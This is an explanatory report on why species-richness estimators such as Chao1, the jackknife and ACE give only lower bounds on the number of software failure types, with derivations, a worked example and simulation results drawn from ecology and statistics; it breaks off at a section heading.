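# Why species-richness estimators give only lower bounds on the number of failure types

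## Failure types, detection probabilities and frequency counts

Species-richness estimators are formulas for estimating how many species live in a place from a sample that has missed some of them. Ecologists developed many of them for insects, birds and plants. Software testers now also use them to estimate the total number of failure types, including those a test campaign missed. The best-known formulas (Chao1, ACE, the jackknife) rely on the types that were seen only once or a few times. When some types are much harder to trigger than others, the estimate is usually too low, sometimes by a large factor, and the test data alone cannot give an upper bound.

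### From butterflies to software

The problem began with the butterflies Corbet collected in Malaya. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) tabulates 620 species by the number of specimens caught, with 118 species caught once and 74 caught twice. Corbet remarked that every collector finds most species rare and only a few common. According to the statistician Bradley Efron, whose account is reprinted in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015), Corbet came home and asked R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch if he went back for another two years. His question concerned the species caught zero times, which the table doesn't count.

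Fisher fitted a smooth series to the counts. The answer people now quote, 75 new species, comes from a later and simpler rule, which takes the 118 species caught once, subtracts the 74 caught twice, adds the 44 caught three times, and keeps alternating. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published that rule in 1956, in *The number of new species covered when a sample is increased*. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, had already given Alan Turing's formula for the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species. A sample shows how many species appeared once, twice and so on, but not how many appeared zero times, and Good mostly did not try to estimate that number.

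In *Estimating the Number of Species*, Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993) reviewed more than 120 references from many fields, with applications to the dies behind an ancient coinage, the size of an author's vocabulary and the errors in a software system. They found the problem of estimating the number of classes "quite resistant to statistical solution", because a sample may miss a large number of very small classes, however many classes it contains.

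*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", applied the ecologists' full set of methods to fuzzing, the automated testing of programs with huge numbers of generated inputs. A species here can be a path through the program, a statement that an input executes, or a bug. Böhme knew of no earlier work within software testing on estimating the total number of species. Statisticians had addressed the problem earlier (the software application in the 1993 review dates from 1988), but they had not given testers a working framework.

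### The sampling model

A tester makes n independent runs of a system that has S failure types. A failure type is a distinct kind of failure, counted once however often it occurs, so a thousand crashes from one faulty line of code are one type. Type i has a detection probability p_i, which is the chance that a single run triggers it and is the same for every run. The tester doesn't know S or any of the p_i, and sees only the types triggered in at least one run.

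Each of these assumptions can fail in practice. If the tester doesn't recognise a repeat, one type is counted as several. The probabilities must stay constant, but a feedback-directed fuzzer changes them by design, because it keeps the inputs that reached something new and mutates them. Böhme argues that this distortion fades as discoveries slow down. If the test generator cannot produce the inputs that would trigger some failure, that failure has p_i = 0 and no amount of testing will reveal it. S is therefore the number of types that this way of testing could find given unlimited time, and users may run into others.

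In Corbet's case each specimen belonged to exactly one species, so the probabilities for the next specimen had to add up to one. Some software properties work the same way, since an input follows only one path. Failures usually don't, because a single run can expose two bugs, violate three assertions, or do nothing wrong. Each failure type therefore gets its own yes-or-no event on every run, and the sum of the p_i is the average number of failure types that a run triggers, which may be 3 or 0.1. The ecological counterpart of a run is a trap or a marked plot of ground rather than a single animal. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, use this model for surveys that record which species each trap or plot contains, and note that the detection probabilities will generally not sum to one.

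Let X_i be the number of runs that trigger type i. With n independent runs and a fixed chance p_i on each, X_i follows the binomial distribution:

P(X_i = k) = C(n, k) · p_i^k · (1 − p_i)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs do the triggering.

The tester's log boils down to frequency counts. The count f_k is the number of failure types that the campaign triggered exactly k times. Types triggered once are singletons, and f_1 counts them; f_2 counts the doubletons. Adding up f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on gives the observed richness S_obs, the number of types seen at least once. The unseen count f_0 is the number of types that exist but never showed up, so

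S = S_obs + f_0

and the whole difficulty of estimating S sits in f_0.

To get the expected value of a frequency count, add up over all types the chance that each lands on exactly k:

E[f_k] = Σ_i C(n, k) · p_i^k · (1 − p_i)^(n − k)

This sum holds even if failures tend to occur together, because expectations add whether or not events are independent. Dependence between types affects only how much the counts vary from one campaign to the next.

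A simpler form is available when the p_i are small. Write λ_i = n·p_i for the number of times the campaign would be expected to trigger type i. Then C(n, k)·p_i^k is close to λ_i^k / k!, and (1 − p_i)^(n − k) is close to e^(−λ_i), which gives the Poisson approximation:

E[f_k] ≈ Σ_i e^(−λ_i) · λ_i^k / k!

The Poisson approximation loses very little accuracy. For a failure type with p = 0.0001 and 10,000 runs, the exact probability of never seeing it is 0.36786, and the Poisson value is 0.36788.

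### Three different questions

The question "how much have we missed?" can have three meanings, and an answer that is good for one can be badly wrong for another.

- **How many failure types exist?** This is the richness S, and the estimators in the title aim at it.
- **How many new types would further testing find?** Corbet's question to Fisher was of this kind, with a second campaign as long as the original one.
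- **How probable is an unseen failure on the next run?** The relevant quantity is the missing mass, the summed detection probabilities of all unseen failure types. It equals the expected number of new types on the next run, as Chao and Colwell point out. The chance of meeting at least one new type cannot exceed it, and is practically equal to it when both are small.

Orlitsky and colleagues show that a single quantity links all three. Suppose the tester makes m further runs, and let t = m/n. The expected number of new types is

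Σ_i e^(−λ_i) · (1 − e^(−t·λ_i))

The left factor is the chance that type i has not appeared in the campaign so far, and the right factor is the chance that the further runs detect it. When m = 1, the right factor is almost exactly p_i, so the sum becomes the expected missing mass. As m grows without limit, the right factor approaches 1 and the sum approaches the expected unseen count.

The questions differ only in how far ahead they look, but this greatly changes how much a rare type counts. A type with a one-in-a-million detection probability adds 1 to S but only a millionth to the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of singletons by the number of runs, can therefore estimate the chance of a new type on the next run well, even though the total number of types cannot be estimated reliably.

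### The example system

In an invented example, a system has 250 failure types, and the campaign consists of 10,000 runs. Of the failure types, 20 are common (p = 0.005), 30 are intermediate (p = 0.0001) and 200 are tail types (p = 0.000001). A tail type is one so rare that the campaign would be expected to trigger it far less than once.

Multiplying by 10,000 gives expected trigger counts of 50, 1 and 0.01. The rest is the Poisson formula:

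- A common type has a chance of e^(−50) of going unseen, about 2 in 10^22. The campaign finds all 20, dozens of times each.
- An intermediate type goes unseen with probability e^(−1) = 0.368. It turns up exactly once with the same probability, 0.368, and exactly twice with half that, 0.184. Thirty such types give 11.0 unseen, 11.0 singletons and 5.5 doubletons.
- A tail type goes unseen with probability e^(−0.01) = 0.990, turns up once with probability 0.0099, and twice with probability 0.00005. Two hundred of them give 198.0 unseen, 2.0 singletons and 0.01 doubletons.

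| Group | Types | λ per type | Expected unseen (f_0) | Expected singletons (f_1) | Expected doubletons (f_2) | Expected seen at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Intermediate | 30 | 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 19.0 |
| Tail | 200 | 0.01 | 198.0 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| All | 250 | | 209.0 | 13.0 | 5.5 | 41.0 |

The tester would have listed about 41 of the 250 failure types. The log would hold roughly 1,030 triggerings, about 1,000 of them from the 20 common types, and would look like that of a fairly well-tested system.

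The true answers to the three questions differ widely. About 209 types remain unseen, and another 10,000 runs would find, on average, about 9 of them (7 intermediate and 2 tail). The expected missing mass is 0.0013, so the next run has about one chance in 770 of revealing a new type. A tester who cares only about the next run might reasonably stop, but one who promised a client a complete list of failure types has found only a sixth of them.

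Later sections put these expected counts into the estimators' formulas, which shows the estimators' systematic error but leaves out chance variation. A real campaign would produce whole-number counts, and 10 or 16 singletons would not be unusual.

### Why the rare types carry the information

The common failures have almost no bearing on the unseen ones, so little is lost by setting aside a thousand observations of them and working from 13 singletons. If the example system had 2,000 common types instead of 20, the observed richness would rise by 1,980, but f_0, f_1 and f_2 would not change. The number of unseen types would also stay the same if the 20 common types were ten times as easy to trigger. A tester therefore could not use anything learned about the common types to tell a system with 209 unseen types from one with none.

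Corbet stopped collecting every specimen of a butterfly species once he had 24 of it, so his counts for the 119 most common species are unreliable. This hardly affects estimates of how many species he never caught.

A singleton is different, because it could so easily have been missed. The Poisson formula makes the connection exact. For any type,

P(X_i = 1) = λ_i · P(X_i = 0)  and  P(X_i = 2) = (λ_i² / 2) · P(X_i = 0)

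Each type's contribution to the expected number of singletons is therefore its contribution to the expected unseen count, multiplied by λ_i. For doubletons the multiplier is λ_i²/2. The counts f_1 and f_2 are thus weighted versions of f_0, so a type that contributes nothing to f_0 also contributes nothing to them. Chao and Colwell likewise explain that frequent species carry negligible information about undetected ones. Böhme's main hypothesis in *STADS* is that almost all the information about undiscovered species lies in the rare species already discovered.

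The low frequency counts are the right place to look for information about unseen types, but they may not contain enough of it. An intermediate type, with λ = 1, contributes as much to the singletons as to the unseen count, whereas a tail type, with λ = 0.01, contributes a hundredth as much to the singletons as to the unseen count and 1/20,000 as much to the doubletons. In the example system, 11 of the 13 singletons and practically all the doubletons come from the intermediate types, while 198 of the 209 unseen types belong to the tail. Chao1, the simplest of the estimators, uses only the observed richness and the numbers of singletons and doubletons.

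## The Chao1 lower bound, step by step

The statistician Anne Chao published the bound in two versions. Her 1984 paper treated a classical occupancy problem, in which balls drop into an unknown number of boxes and some boxes stay empty. Chao (1987), *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, extended the argument to trapped and released animals, some of which are easier to catch than others. Chao and Colwell recall that the results began as pure mathematics and that other fields rarely used them for the next ten years. In 1994 Colwell and Coddington applied both formulas to species counts and named them Chao1 and Chao2.

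### Three sums and one inequality

With k set to 0, 1 and 2, the exact sum for E[f_k] becomes

E[f_0] = Σ_i (1 − p_i)^n

E[f_1] = Σ_i n · p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n − 1)

E[f_2] = Σ_i (n(n − 1)/2) · p_i² · (1 − p_i)^(n − 2)

What links the first sum to the other two is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result that holds for any two lists of real numbers a_i and b_i:

(Σ_i a_i²) · (Σ_i b_i²) ≥ (Σ_i a_i · b_i)²

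The trick is to choose lists that turn these three sums into the three expected counts. Take

a_i = (1 − p_i)^(n/2)  and  b_i = p_i · (1 − p_i)^((n − 2)/2)

Then a_i² is the chance that type i goes unseen, and adding it up over all types gives E[f_0]. The product a_i · b_i equals p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n − 1), which adds up to E[f_1]/n. Finally, b_i² equals p_i² · (1 − p_i)^(n − 2), which adds up to E[f_2] divided by n(n − 1)/2. The inequality becomes

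E[f_0] · E[f_2] / (n(n − 1)/2) ≥ (E[f_1]/n)²

and, after rearranging,

E[f_0] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) · E[f_1]² / (2 · E[f_2])

The argument requires no information about how many types exist or how their detection probabilities vary. Chao and Colwell show that it also works if the p_i are random draws from an unknown distribution, with integrals in place of the sums.

The theorem is about averages over many hypothetical campaigns. To get an estimate from one real campaign, the tester replaces the expected counts with the observed f_1 and f_2. This approximation is rough when the counts are small.

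### The formula and its variants

Adding the types already seen gives the estimator:

Ŝ = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) · f_1² / (2 · f_2)

Strictly speaking this is Chao2, the version for incidence data, which record whether each run triggered each type. Chao1 is the version for counts of individuals, and most people write it without the first factor:

Ŝ = S_obs + f_1² / (2 · f_2)

With 10,000 runs the factor is 0.9999, so this report calls both versions Chao1. The factor matters more when there are few runs. Chao and Colwell give the example of a bird survey with 12 half-hour counts in an Australian national park, which recorded 27 species, 9 of them in only one count and 4 in exactly two. The formula gives (11/12) × 81/8, or 9.3, unseen species and a total of 36.3. Without the factor, the total would be 37.1.

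The formula is undefined when f_2 is zero, so in that case Chao and Colwell replace f_1²/(2 · f_2) with f_1 · (f_1 − 1)/2. For a log with 13 singletons and no doubletons, this gives an estimate of 78 unseen types, a little below the 84.5 that the ordinary formula gives with one doubleton.

The bias-corrected version avoids the problem by using f_1 · (f_1 − 1) / (2 · (f_2 + 1)) for every log. If f_1 behaves like a Poisson count, the average of f_1² is larger than the square of the expected f_1, whereas the average of f_1 · (f_1 − 1) equals it. The added 1 in the denominator offsets the upward bias from dividing by a small and variable number. For a log with 41 types seen, 13 singletons and 5 doubletons, the plain formula gives 57.9 and the corrected one 54. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) point out in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* that the derivation of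 the corrected form assumes, among other things, that all species are equally easy to find. The correction adjusts for chance variation around the bound but doesn't reduce the shortfall that heterogeneity causes.

### Where the shortfall comes from

The example system's expected counts round to 41.0 types seen, 13.0 singletons and 5.5 doubletons. With the unrounded counts, the formula gives 15.3 unseen types and a total of 56.3, compared with the system's true total of 250.

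Without the 200 tail types, the expected counts for the other 50 are 39.0 types seen, 11.0 singletons and 5.5 doubletons, and the formula returns 50, the correct number. Putting the tail back therefore raises the estimate by about 6. Two of those 6 are tail types that the campaign caught.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns into an equality only when b_i/a_i is the same for every type, which here means that all detection probabilities are equal. Real failure types never satisfy that condition, and on the face of it the example system without its tail doesn't either, since its common types are fifty times as easy to trigger as its intermediate ones. Yet the formula got it right. The gap between the two sides of the inequality explains why. In the Poisson approximation it is

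2 · E[f_0] · E[f_2] − E[f_1]² = Σ e^(−λ_i) · e^(−λ_j) · (λ_i − λ_j)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of different types. Each pair adds the squared difference between its two expected trigger counts, weighted by both types' chances of going unseen. Common types almost never go unseen, so any pair that includes one adds practically nothing, however large the difference. Two types of the same kind add nothing either, because their difference is zero.

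The remaining 6,000 pairs each combine one intermediate type and one tail type. Their contributions add up to 2,142, and dividing by 2 · E[f_2], which is 11.06, gives 193.7. This is the whole difference between the 209.0 unseen types and the 15.3 estimated. Chao and Colwell therefore relax the equality condition, saying that the estimate is nearly unbiased if the rare species have about the same detection probabilities, regardless of those of the frequent species. This offers a tester limited reassurance, because the condition concerns the types on which the log has the least data.

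### The same bound from Turing's reasoning

Chao and Colwell also derive the formula from the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, f_1/n. Dividing the missing mass by the average detection probability of the unseen types would give the number of those types. The tester doesn't know this average, but can estimate the average for a neighbouring group, the singletons.

Imagine one more run. Any singleton that it triggers becomes a doubleton. Since the order of the runs makes no difference, the last run of the enlarged campaign is as likely as any other to contain one of the 2 · f_2 triggerings that belong to doubletons. So the extra run should trigger about 2 · f_2/n of the singletons again, and dividing by f_1 gives their average detection probability. With Chao and Colwell's slightly different divisor, it is

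2 · f_2 / ((n − 1) · f_1)

Unseen types should on average be no easier to trigger than singletons. To become a singleton a type has to turn up, and the types with higher probabilities do so more often. Dividing the missing mass by the singletons' average therefore means dividing by too large a number, which gives too few unseen types:

(f_1/n) ÷ (2 · f_2 / ((n − 1) · f_1)) = ((n − 1)/n) · f_1² / (2 · f_2)

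This gives the same bound as before and also shows how far off the estimate will be. In the example system, the singletons have an average detection probability of about 0.000085, because most of them are intermediate types. The unseen types average 0.0000062, because nearly all of them belong to the tail. The first figure is 13.6 times the second, so the estimated number of unseen types is the true number divided by 13.6.

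In general, the bound recovers a fraction 1/(1 + c²) of the unseen types, where c is the standard deviation of λ among those types divided by its mean. It recovers all of them when c is 0 and half when c is 1. In the example system, c² is about 12.6.

The formula can also be read as a forecast. At the end of the campaign, new types are arriving at a rate of f_1/n per run, and that rate is falling by a proportion of about 2 · f_2/(n · f_1) with each run. If that proportional decline stayed constant, the total still to come would be f_1²/(2 · f_2). The expected number of unseen types after n runs is Σ e^(−p_i · n), a separate exponential for every type, so the decline is constant only if the types still missing share one detection probability, which is the equality condition again. In a mixed system the easier types are found first, and the proportional decline slows. Béguinot (2014), in *An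 Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species*, derives a similar condition by algebra, finding that the formula is centred, rather than low, when the number of unrecorded species falls exponentially as the sample grows. He suggests that many natural communities come close to this, which is hard to accept under the sampling model used here because natural communities have a few common species and many rare ones.

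A tester can check the forecast by doing more runs. Chao and Colwell give an equation for the extra effort needed to reach the estimated total, defined as the point at which the expected number of singletons falls below one half. For the example system, it gives about 61,500 more runs. By then the tester would have seen about 64 types, more than the estimated 56, and would still have about 13 singletons, as many as before the extra runs. A singleton count that doesn't fall with more testing is a fairly good sign that the estimate was only a bound.

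### What "lower bound" means

The theorem compares expected values, so the estimate from a single campaign can fall above or below the true total. In the example system without its tail, the true total is 50. A campaign that found 39 types, with 14 singletons and 4 doubletons instead of the expected 11.0 and 5.5, would be quite ordinary, and Chao1 would return 63.5.

Böhning and van der Heijden (2015), in *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, tested the estimator on simulated registers in which each of 200 people had some chance of being listed on each occasion. When everyone had the same chance, 0.1, a thousand simulations with five occasions gave an average estimate of 202 with a standard deviation of 52, so a large share of the individual estimates must have been above 200. When half the people had a chance of 0.3 and the other half 0.05, the average estimate was 54 too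 low with five occasions and 34 too low with ten. The standard deviations were only 13 and 10, much smaller than these shortfalls.

When people have unequal probabilities of being observed, a longer observation period should give a higher estimate, because more occasions turn up more of the hidden people and reduce the shortfall. Böhning and van der Heijden made this point in reply to a claim that a sound estimate should be about the same from half the observation period as from the whole. The theory therefore predicts that an estimate of failure types will keep rising as testing continues.

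The confidence interval needs more care than the estimate itself. Write f̂_0 for the estimated unseen count. Chao treated the logarithm of f̂_0 as roughly normal, which keeps the lower end of the interval from dropping below the number of types already seen. For a long campaign her variance estimate is

V = f_2 · [ (1/4) · (f_1/f_2)^4 + (f_1/f_2)^3 + (1/2) · (f_1/f_2)² ]

and the 95% interval runs from S_obs + f̂_0/R to S_obs + f̂_0 · R, where

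R = exp(1.96 · √(ln(1 + V/f̂_0²)))

For the bird survey, this gives an interval of 29.1 to 68.8 around the estimate of 36.3. For the example system, using the expected counts, V is 130, R is 3.67, and the interval is 45 to 97. The true total is more than two and a half times the upper limit.

The arithmetic is correct, but the interval describes how much the estimate would vary from one campaign to the next, and the estimate varies around the bound. Chao and Colwell call it a confidence interval for S, which is misleading unless the equality condition holds. The lower end is still useful, because if the bound is very probably above 45, then S is too. The upper end doesn't limit S, so a tester who reports "between 45 and 97 failure types, with 95% confidence" is claiming an upper limit that the data don't support.

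Larger counts make this worse. Suppose a system has a hundred times as many types of each kind, 25,000 in all, and the tester again makes 10,000 runs. The estimate becomes 5,628 and the interval shrinks to roughly 5,420 to 5,870. The estimate looks precise, but it misses more than three quarters of the types.

### What the bound takes for granted

Heterogeneity by itself cannot push the bound above the truth. Violations of the sampling model can push it either way.

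The first assumption is that tests are independent. If the tester accidentally executes every test twice and always gets the same result both times, no type can appear exactly once. Then f_1 is zero, and the formula returns S_obs, which implies that no types are missing. Milder clustering, such as batches of near-identical inputs, also lowers the estimate by turning would-be singletons into doubletons or more. *A Lower Bound Model for Multiple Record Systems Estimation with Heterogeneous Catchability* (Rivest, 2011) extends Chao's bound to dependent lists, provided the analyst knows which lists are dependent.

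The probabilities also have to stay fixed. Drift unrelated to the results does little harm as long as each type's chance on any one run stays small, because the number of triggerings is still close to Poisson. Changes that depend on what the campaign has found can distort the estimate, and both guided fuzzing and repair cause such changes. If developers fix every fault the first time it shows up, each observed type appears exactly once. In the example system, that would mean 41 singletons and no doubletons, and the rule for f_2 = 0 would return 41 + 820 = 861 failure types when there are 250. Testers who use Chao1 therefore have to test a frozen version of the system, or at least keep recording failures that developers have already fixed.

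A similar overestimate can arise when the tester runs a finite suite without repeating any test. Suppose 100 failure types exist and exactly two test cases in the suite trigger each one. After running a random half of the suite, the tester can expect 50 singletons, 25 doubletons and 25 unseen types. The formula estimates 50 unseen types, for a total of 125. Chao and Colwell note that the original inequality assumes sampling with replacement, and they review a modified version for sampling without replacement.

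This probably explains an odd result in Schmitz and Rahmann's simulations. Chao1's estimates were close to or below the true number of species for most of the nine populations, but for one population they were too high once the sample contained more than 40% of all individuals. According to the reported settings, half the species in that population had fewer than two individuals each on average. When individuals are sampled without replacement, a species with only one individual can never become a doubleton.

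Lastly, the tester has to recognise repeats of the same failure type. If the tester (or a script that sorts crashes by their stack traces) misfiles 1% of the example campaign's 1,000 common triggerings as new failure types, the log gains ten false singletons. The estimate rises from 56 to 99, because the formula squares the number of singletons. The higher estimate looks more realistic, but the increase comes entirely from misfiled repeats.

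The opposite mistake, recording two different faults as one type, removes types from the count and usually lowers the estimate. Cleaning the data too aggressively has the same effect. Schmitz and Rahmann report that biologists who sequence microbes often delete singletons because many are sequencing errors. Chao1 depends most on the number of singletons, and Schmitz and Rahmann say its lower bounds are accurate only if that number is correct.

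### How large the error can be

*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) notes that, despite the estimator's popularity, little was known about it beyond the original analysis of its expected value. The paper proves a limit on the estimator's worst-case mean squared error, the average squared difference between estimate and truth. The limit applies to a slightly altered formula, f_1²/(2 · (f_2 + 1)), and assumes that every type has a detection probability of at least 1/k for some known number k, which Chao's inequality does not require. Once the number of observations n reaches k, the worst-case error is smaller than that of reporting S_obs by a factor of at least (k/n)^4, apart from terms that matter less as n grows.

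Their proof also limits the gap between the expected unseen count and Chao's bound. Rajaraman and colleagues state the limit for probabilities that add up to one, but this step of the proof doesn't use that condition, so it carries over to failure types. If there are S types and none has an expected trigger count below c, the gap is at most

S · e^(−c) / (1 + c/0.557)²

If there are 250 types and the campaign is expected to trigger each at least once (c = 1), Chao's bound falls short by at most 12, whereas the count of types seen could fall short by 92. If the minimum expected count is 0.1, Chao's bound could fall short by up to 163. If it is 0.01, the value for the tail types in the example system, the limit rises to 239 of the 250 types, which guarantees very little. The actual shortfall in that system is 194, not far below the limit.

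## The jackknife and ACE: usually too low, but not guaranteed to be

Chao1 is designed to give a lower bound, while the jackknife and ACE, which ecologists often report next to it, are meant to estimate the total itself. On the example system they do hardly any better than Chao1, and all the estimates fall about 190 short of the true total of 250 failure types. Unlike Chao1, the jackknife and ACE can also exceed the true total even when the sampling model holds exactly and there is no random sampling error.

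### Extrapolating from shorter campaigns

The jackknife is a general method for reducing an estimate's bias by checking how the estimate changes when the analyst leaves out some of the data. Burnham and Overton (1978), in *Estimation of the size of a closed population*, applied it to trapped animals. They let each animal's capture probability come from an arbitrary distribution and derived a formula that only adds and subtracts multiples of the capture frequencies. According to *1st Order Jackknife*, a help page for Pisces Conservation's ecological software, Heltshe and Forrester independently developed the simplest version in 1983.

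The starting point is S_obs. Suppose that its expected value after n runs is

E[S_obs(n)] = S + a_1/n + a_2/n² + …

with unknown constants a_1, a_2 and so on. *A Few Equivalent Perspectives on Jackknife Bias Correction* (a 2022 article on the method) calls a series of this kind perhaps the most common way to understand the jackknife. If the terms after a_1/n are small, campaigns of two different lengths are enough to eliminate a_1.

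The tester has only one campaign but can create a shorter one by deleting a run. A failure type drops off the list only if it is a singleton and the deleted run is the one that triggered it. Each singleton therefore disappears in exactly one of the n possible deletions, and the list of types seen in n − 1 runs is shorter by f_1/n on average. Multiplying the full count by n, multiplying the shortened count by n − 1 and subtracting cancels a_1 and leaves S:

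Ŝ_1 = n · S_obs − (n − 1) · (S_obs − f_1/n) = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) · f_1

For a long campaign, the first-order jackknife estimate is S_obs + f_1, so the estimated number of unseen types equals the number of singletons, f_1.

The second-order jackknife also deletes runs two at a time, which makes it possible to cancel a_2. Colling, in *Richness Estimation and Completeness*, a guide to a software package for ecologists, gives the result as

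Ŝ_2 = S_obs + ((2n − 3)/n) · f_1 − ((n − 2)²/(n(n − 1))) · f_2

or about S_obs + 2f_1 − f_2 when n is large. Burnham and Overton went as far as the fifth order. In a long campaign the third-order version adds 3f_1 − 3f_2 + f_3 to S_obs, and the higher orders continue the pattern, with binomial coefficients and alternating signs.

For a fixed set of failure types, the bias of S_obs is −Σ(1 − p_i)^n, which shrinks exponentially and cannot be expanded in powers of 1/n as the jackknife requires. The bias is close to a_1/n if the detection probabilities are spread evenly down to zero, and the expected numbers of singletons and unseen types then become equal as testing goes on. The method includes no check that the probabilities are spread this way. Bunge and Fitzpatrick quote the statistician Warren Esty, who thought that the jackknife relied on "a very inaccurate polynomial approximation" and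 advised against using it.

### When the jackknife overshoots

In the Poisson approximation, the average error of the first-order jackknife is easy to write down:

E[Ŝ_1] − S = E[f_1] − E[f_0] = Σ_i e^(−λ_i) · (λ_i − 1)

A type lowers the jackknife estimate if the campaign is expected to trigger it less than once (λ < 1) and raises the estimate if λ is above 1. One type can add at most 0.135, at λ = 2, whereas a tail type with λ = 0.01 subtracts 0.98. Offsetting one such tail type takes about seven types at λ = 2, so the jackknife usually falls short when there is a tail. If all types are equally easy to trigger, the estimate is right at λ = 1, 13.5% too high at λ = 2, and nearly right again once λ is large and the campaign has found almost everything.

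For the second-order jackknife, each type contributes e^(−λ) · (2λ − 1 − λ²/2). This is positive when λ is between 2 − √2 and 2 + √2, or about 0.59 and 3.41, and it peaks at 0.21 when λ is near 1.27. The second-order version can therefore overshoot by more than the first-order one, and can start doing so earlier in the campaign.

In the example system, the first-order jackknife estimate is 41.0 + 13.0 = 54.0 and the second-order estimate is 61.5. The intermediate types, with λ = 1, contribute no error to the first-order estimate, and the tail types account for its entire shortfall of 196.

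In *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model*, Chiu (2023) simulated communities of 1,000 species and drew 1,000 data sets for each combination of community and sample size. In one community, all species were equally common, so a sample of n individuals contained n/1,000 of each on average, and the formula above predicts the jackknife's error.

| Individuals sampled | λ per species | Predicted error | Average error in Chiu's simulation |
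|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| 2,000 | 2 | +135 | +135 |
| 4,000 | 4 | +55 | +55 |
| 8,000 | 8 | +2 | +2 |

With 2,000 individuals, none of the jackknife's 95% confidence intervals contained the true number. Chao1 averaged 1,000.5 on the same data.

Heterogeneity did not always prevent the overshoot. Chiu's most uneven community had a few very common species, and abundance declined as a power of rank. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 8,000 individuals, the average jackknife estimate rose from 629 to 862, 1,040 and 1,080, so its overestimate doubled from 40 to 80 species over the last step. Chao1 gave 786, 900, 971 and 994. The extra data made the jackknife worse because, under the abundance formula, even the rarest species had an expected count of about 1.5 in the largest sample, so every species contributed to the overestimate. The unevenness came from the common species, and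 the community had no real tail of rare ones.

When abundances followed an exponential distribution, which has many more species with abundances near zero, the jackknife estimate rose from 750 to 990 but stayed too low throughout. Chiu concludes that the jackknife is unbiased only within a limited range of sample sizes. A tester who doesn't know the λ values can't tell whether a campaign is inside that range.

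In *Estimation of Animal Abundance When Capture Probabilities Are Low and Heterogeneous*, Rosenberg, Overton and Anthony (1995) found the same change from underestimating to overestimating in a setting closer to test runs. They modelled flying squirrels in Oregon as populations of 40 animals, trapped for 6, 12 or 21 nights, and simulated 2,000 data sets for each case. In the population hardest to catch, 27 animals had a nightly capture probability of 0.05 and 13 had 0.10. After 6 nights, the expected number of captures per animal was below 1 in both groups, and the first-order jackknife was 44% too low on average. After 21 nights, the expected number was above 1 in both groups, and the jackknife was 6% too high on average.

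Chao's formula was also too high on average in this population, by 12% after both 6 and 12 nights. With so few animals, chance variation in the counts can lift its average above the bound. Its typical error after 6 nights was 31 animals in a population of 40, compared with 18 for the first-order jackknife. The jackknife is steadier because it adds the number of singletons instead of squaring it, which is an advantage when the counts are small.

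### Choosing an order

Higher-order jackknives remove more terms of the series, but they don't necessarily correct for a long tail. For the example system, the first five orders give 54.0, 61.5, 65.3, 66.7 and 66.9. A tester would probably conclude from these estimates that the sequence was levelling off at 67.

The estimate for the intermediate types settles down, with the fifth-order formula putting their number at 35 when there are 30. Tail types barely affect the estimate, because each contributes only about λ to the expected singletons, so moving up one order recovers only about another 1% of the tail. The first-order estimate also cannot exceed twice the number of types seen, because f_1 cannot exceed S_obs. For a log with 41 types, that limit is 82, however many types exist. The limit for the second-order formula is 123.

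Higher-order estimates are also less precise. Bunge and Fitzpatrick cite a result by Doss and Sethuraman, who showed that when a problem has no unbiased estimator, reducing the bias of a biased one necessarily increases its variance. Burnham and Overton therefore chose the order by a sequence of significance tests, moving up an order only if the new estimate differed significantly from the old one. In the example system, the second-order estimate exceeds the first-order one by 7.5, with a standard error of a little over 4. The difference falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, so the tester would report the first-order estimate of 54.

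In the squirrel simulations, the testing procedure did worse than staying with a low order. After 21 nights in the hardest population, the selected jackknife was 14.5% too high and the fifth-order one 25% too high. Rosenberg and colleagues, one of whom had invented the method with Burnham, recommended the first- or second-order version and at least 12 nights of trapping. In *Robust estimation of population size when capture probabilities vary among animals* (1979), Burnham and Overton claimed only that the method was robust to "moderate variations" in capture probability of the kind found in short trapping studies. A five-thousandfold difference between common and tail failure types is too large to count as moderate.

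### Dividing by the coverage

ACE starts from sample coverage, the share of total detection probability that belongs to types already seen. If all types were equally easy to trigger, a campaign that had found 80% of them would have a coverage of 80%. Dividing the number of types seen by the coverage would then give the total:

S = S_obs / C

Good's result gives 1 − f_1/N as an estimate of the coverage C, where N is the total number of triggerings in the log. Bunge and Fitzpatrick trace the resulting estimator to Darroch and Ratcliff, who found in 1980 that it was nearly as efficient as maximum likelihood for classes of equal size.

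For unequal types the ratio is too low. With expected counts in place of observed ones, and λ̄ for the average of the λ_i, the shortfall is

S − S_obs/C = (1/C) · Σ_i e^(−λ_i) · (1 − λ_i/λ̄)

Types that are harder than average contribute positive terms to the sum, and easier types contribute negative ones. The factor e^(−λ_i) gives the harder types more weight, so the sum cannot be negative.

In 1992 Chao and Lee published a correction for this shortfall, in *Estimating the Number of Classes via Sample Coverage*. It uses the squared coefficient of variation γ², which is the variance of the λ_i divided by the square of their mean. If the λ_i don't differ much, a straight line is a good approximation to e^(−λ_i) near the average, and the sum above reduces to about f_1 · γ². The corrected estimator is

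Ŝ = S_obs/C + (f_1/C) · γ²

*Estimating the Number of Species via a Martingale Estimating Function* (Chao, Yip and Lin, 1996) later showed that it belongs to a wider class of estimators that also includes the maximum likelihood estimator for equal probabilities.

The correction has to be estimated from the data, and very common types can inflate it. Suppose a system has only the 30 intermediate types of the example system and one more type that a tenth of all runs trigger. After 10,000 runs, that one type accounts for about 1,000 of the 1,030 triggerings, which makes the estimated variation enormous. This raises the estimate of hidden types, so the formula returns about 221 types instead of 31, even though the sampling is sound and there is no tail of rarer types.

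### The cut-off between rare and abundant types

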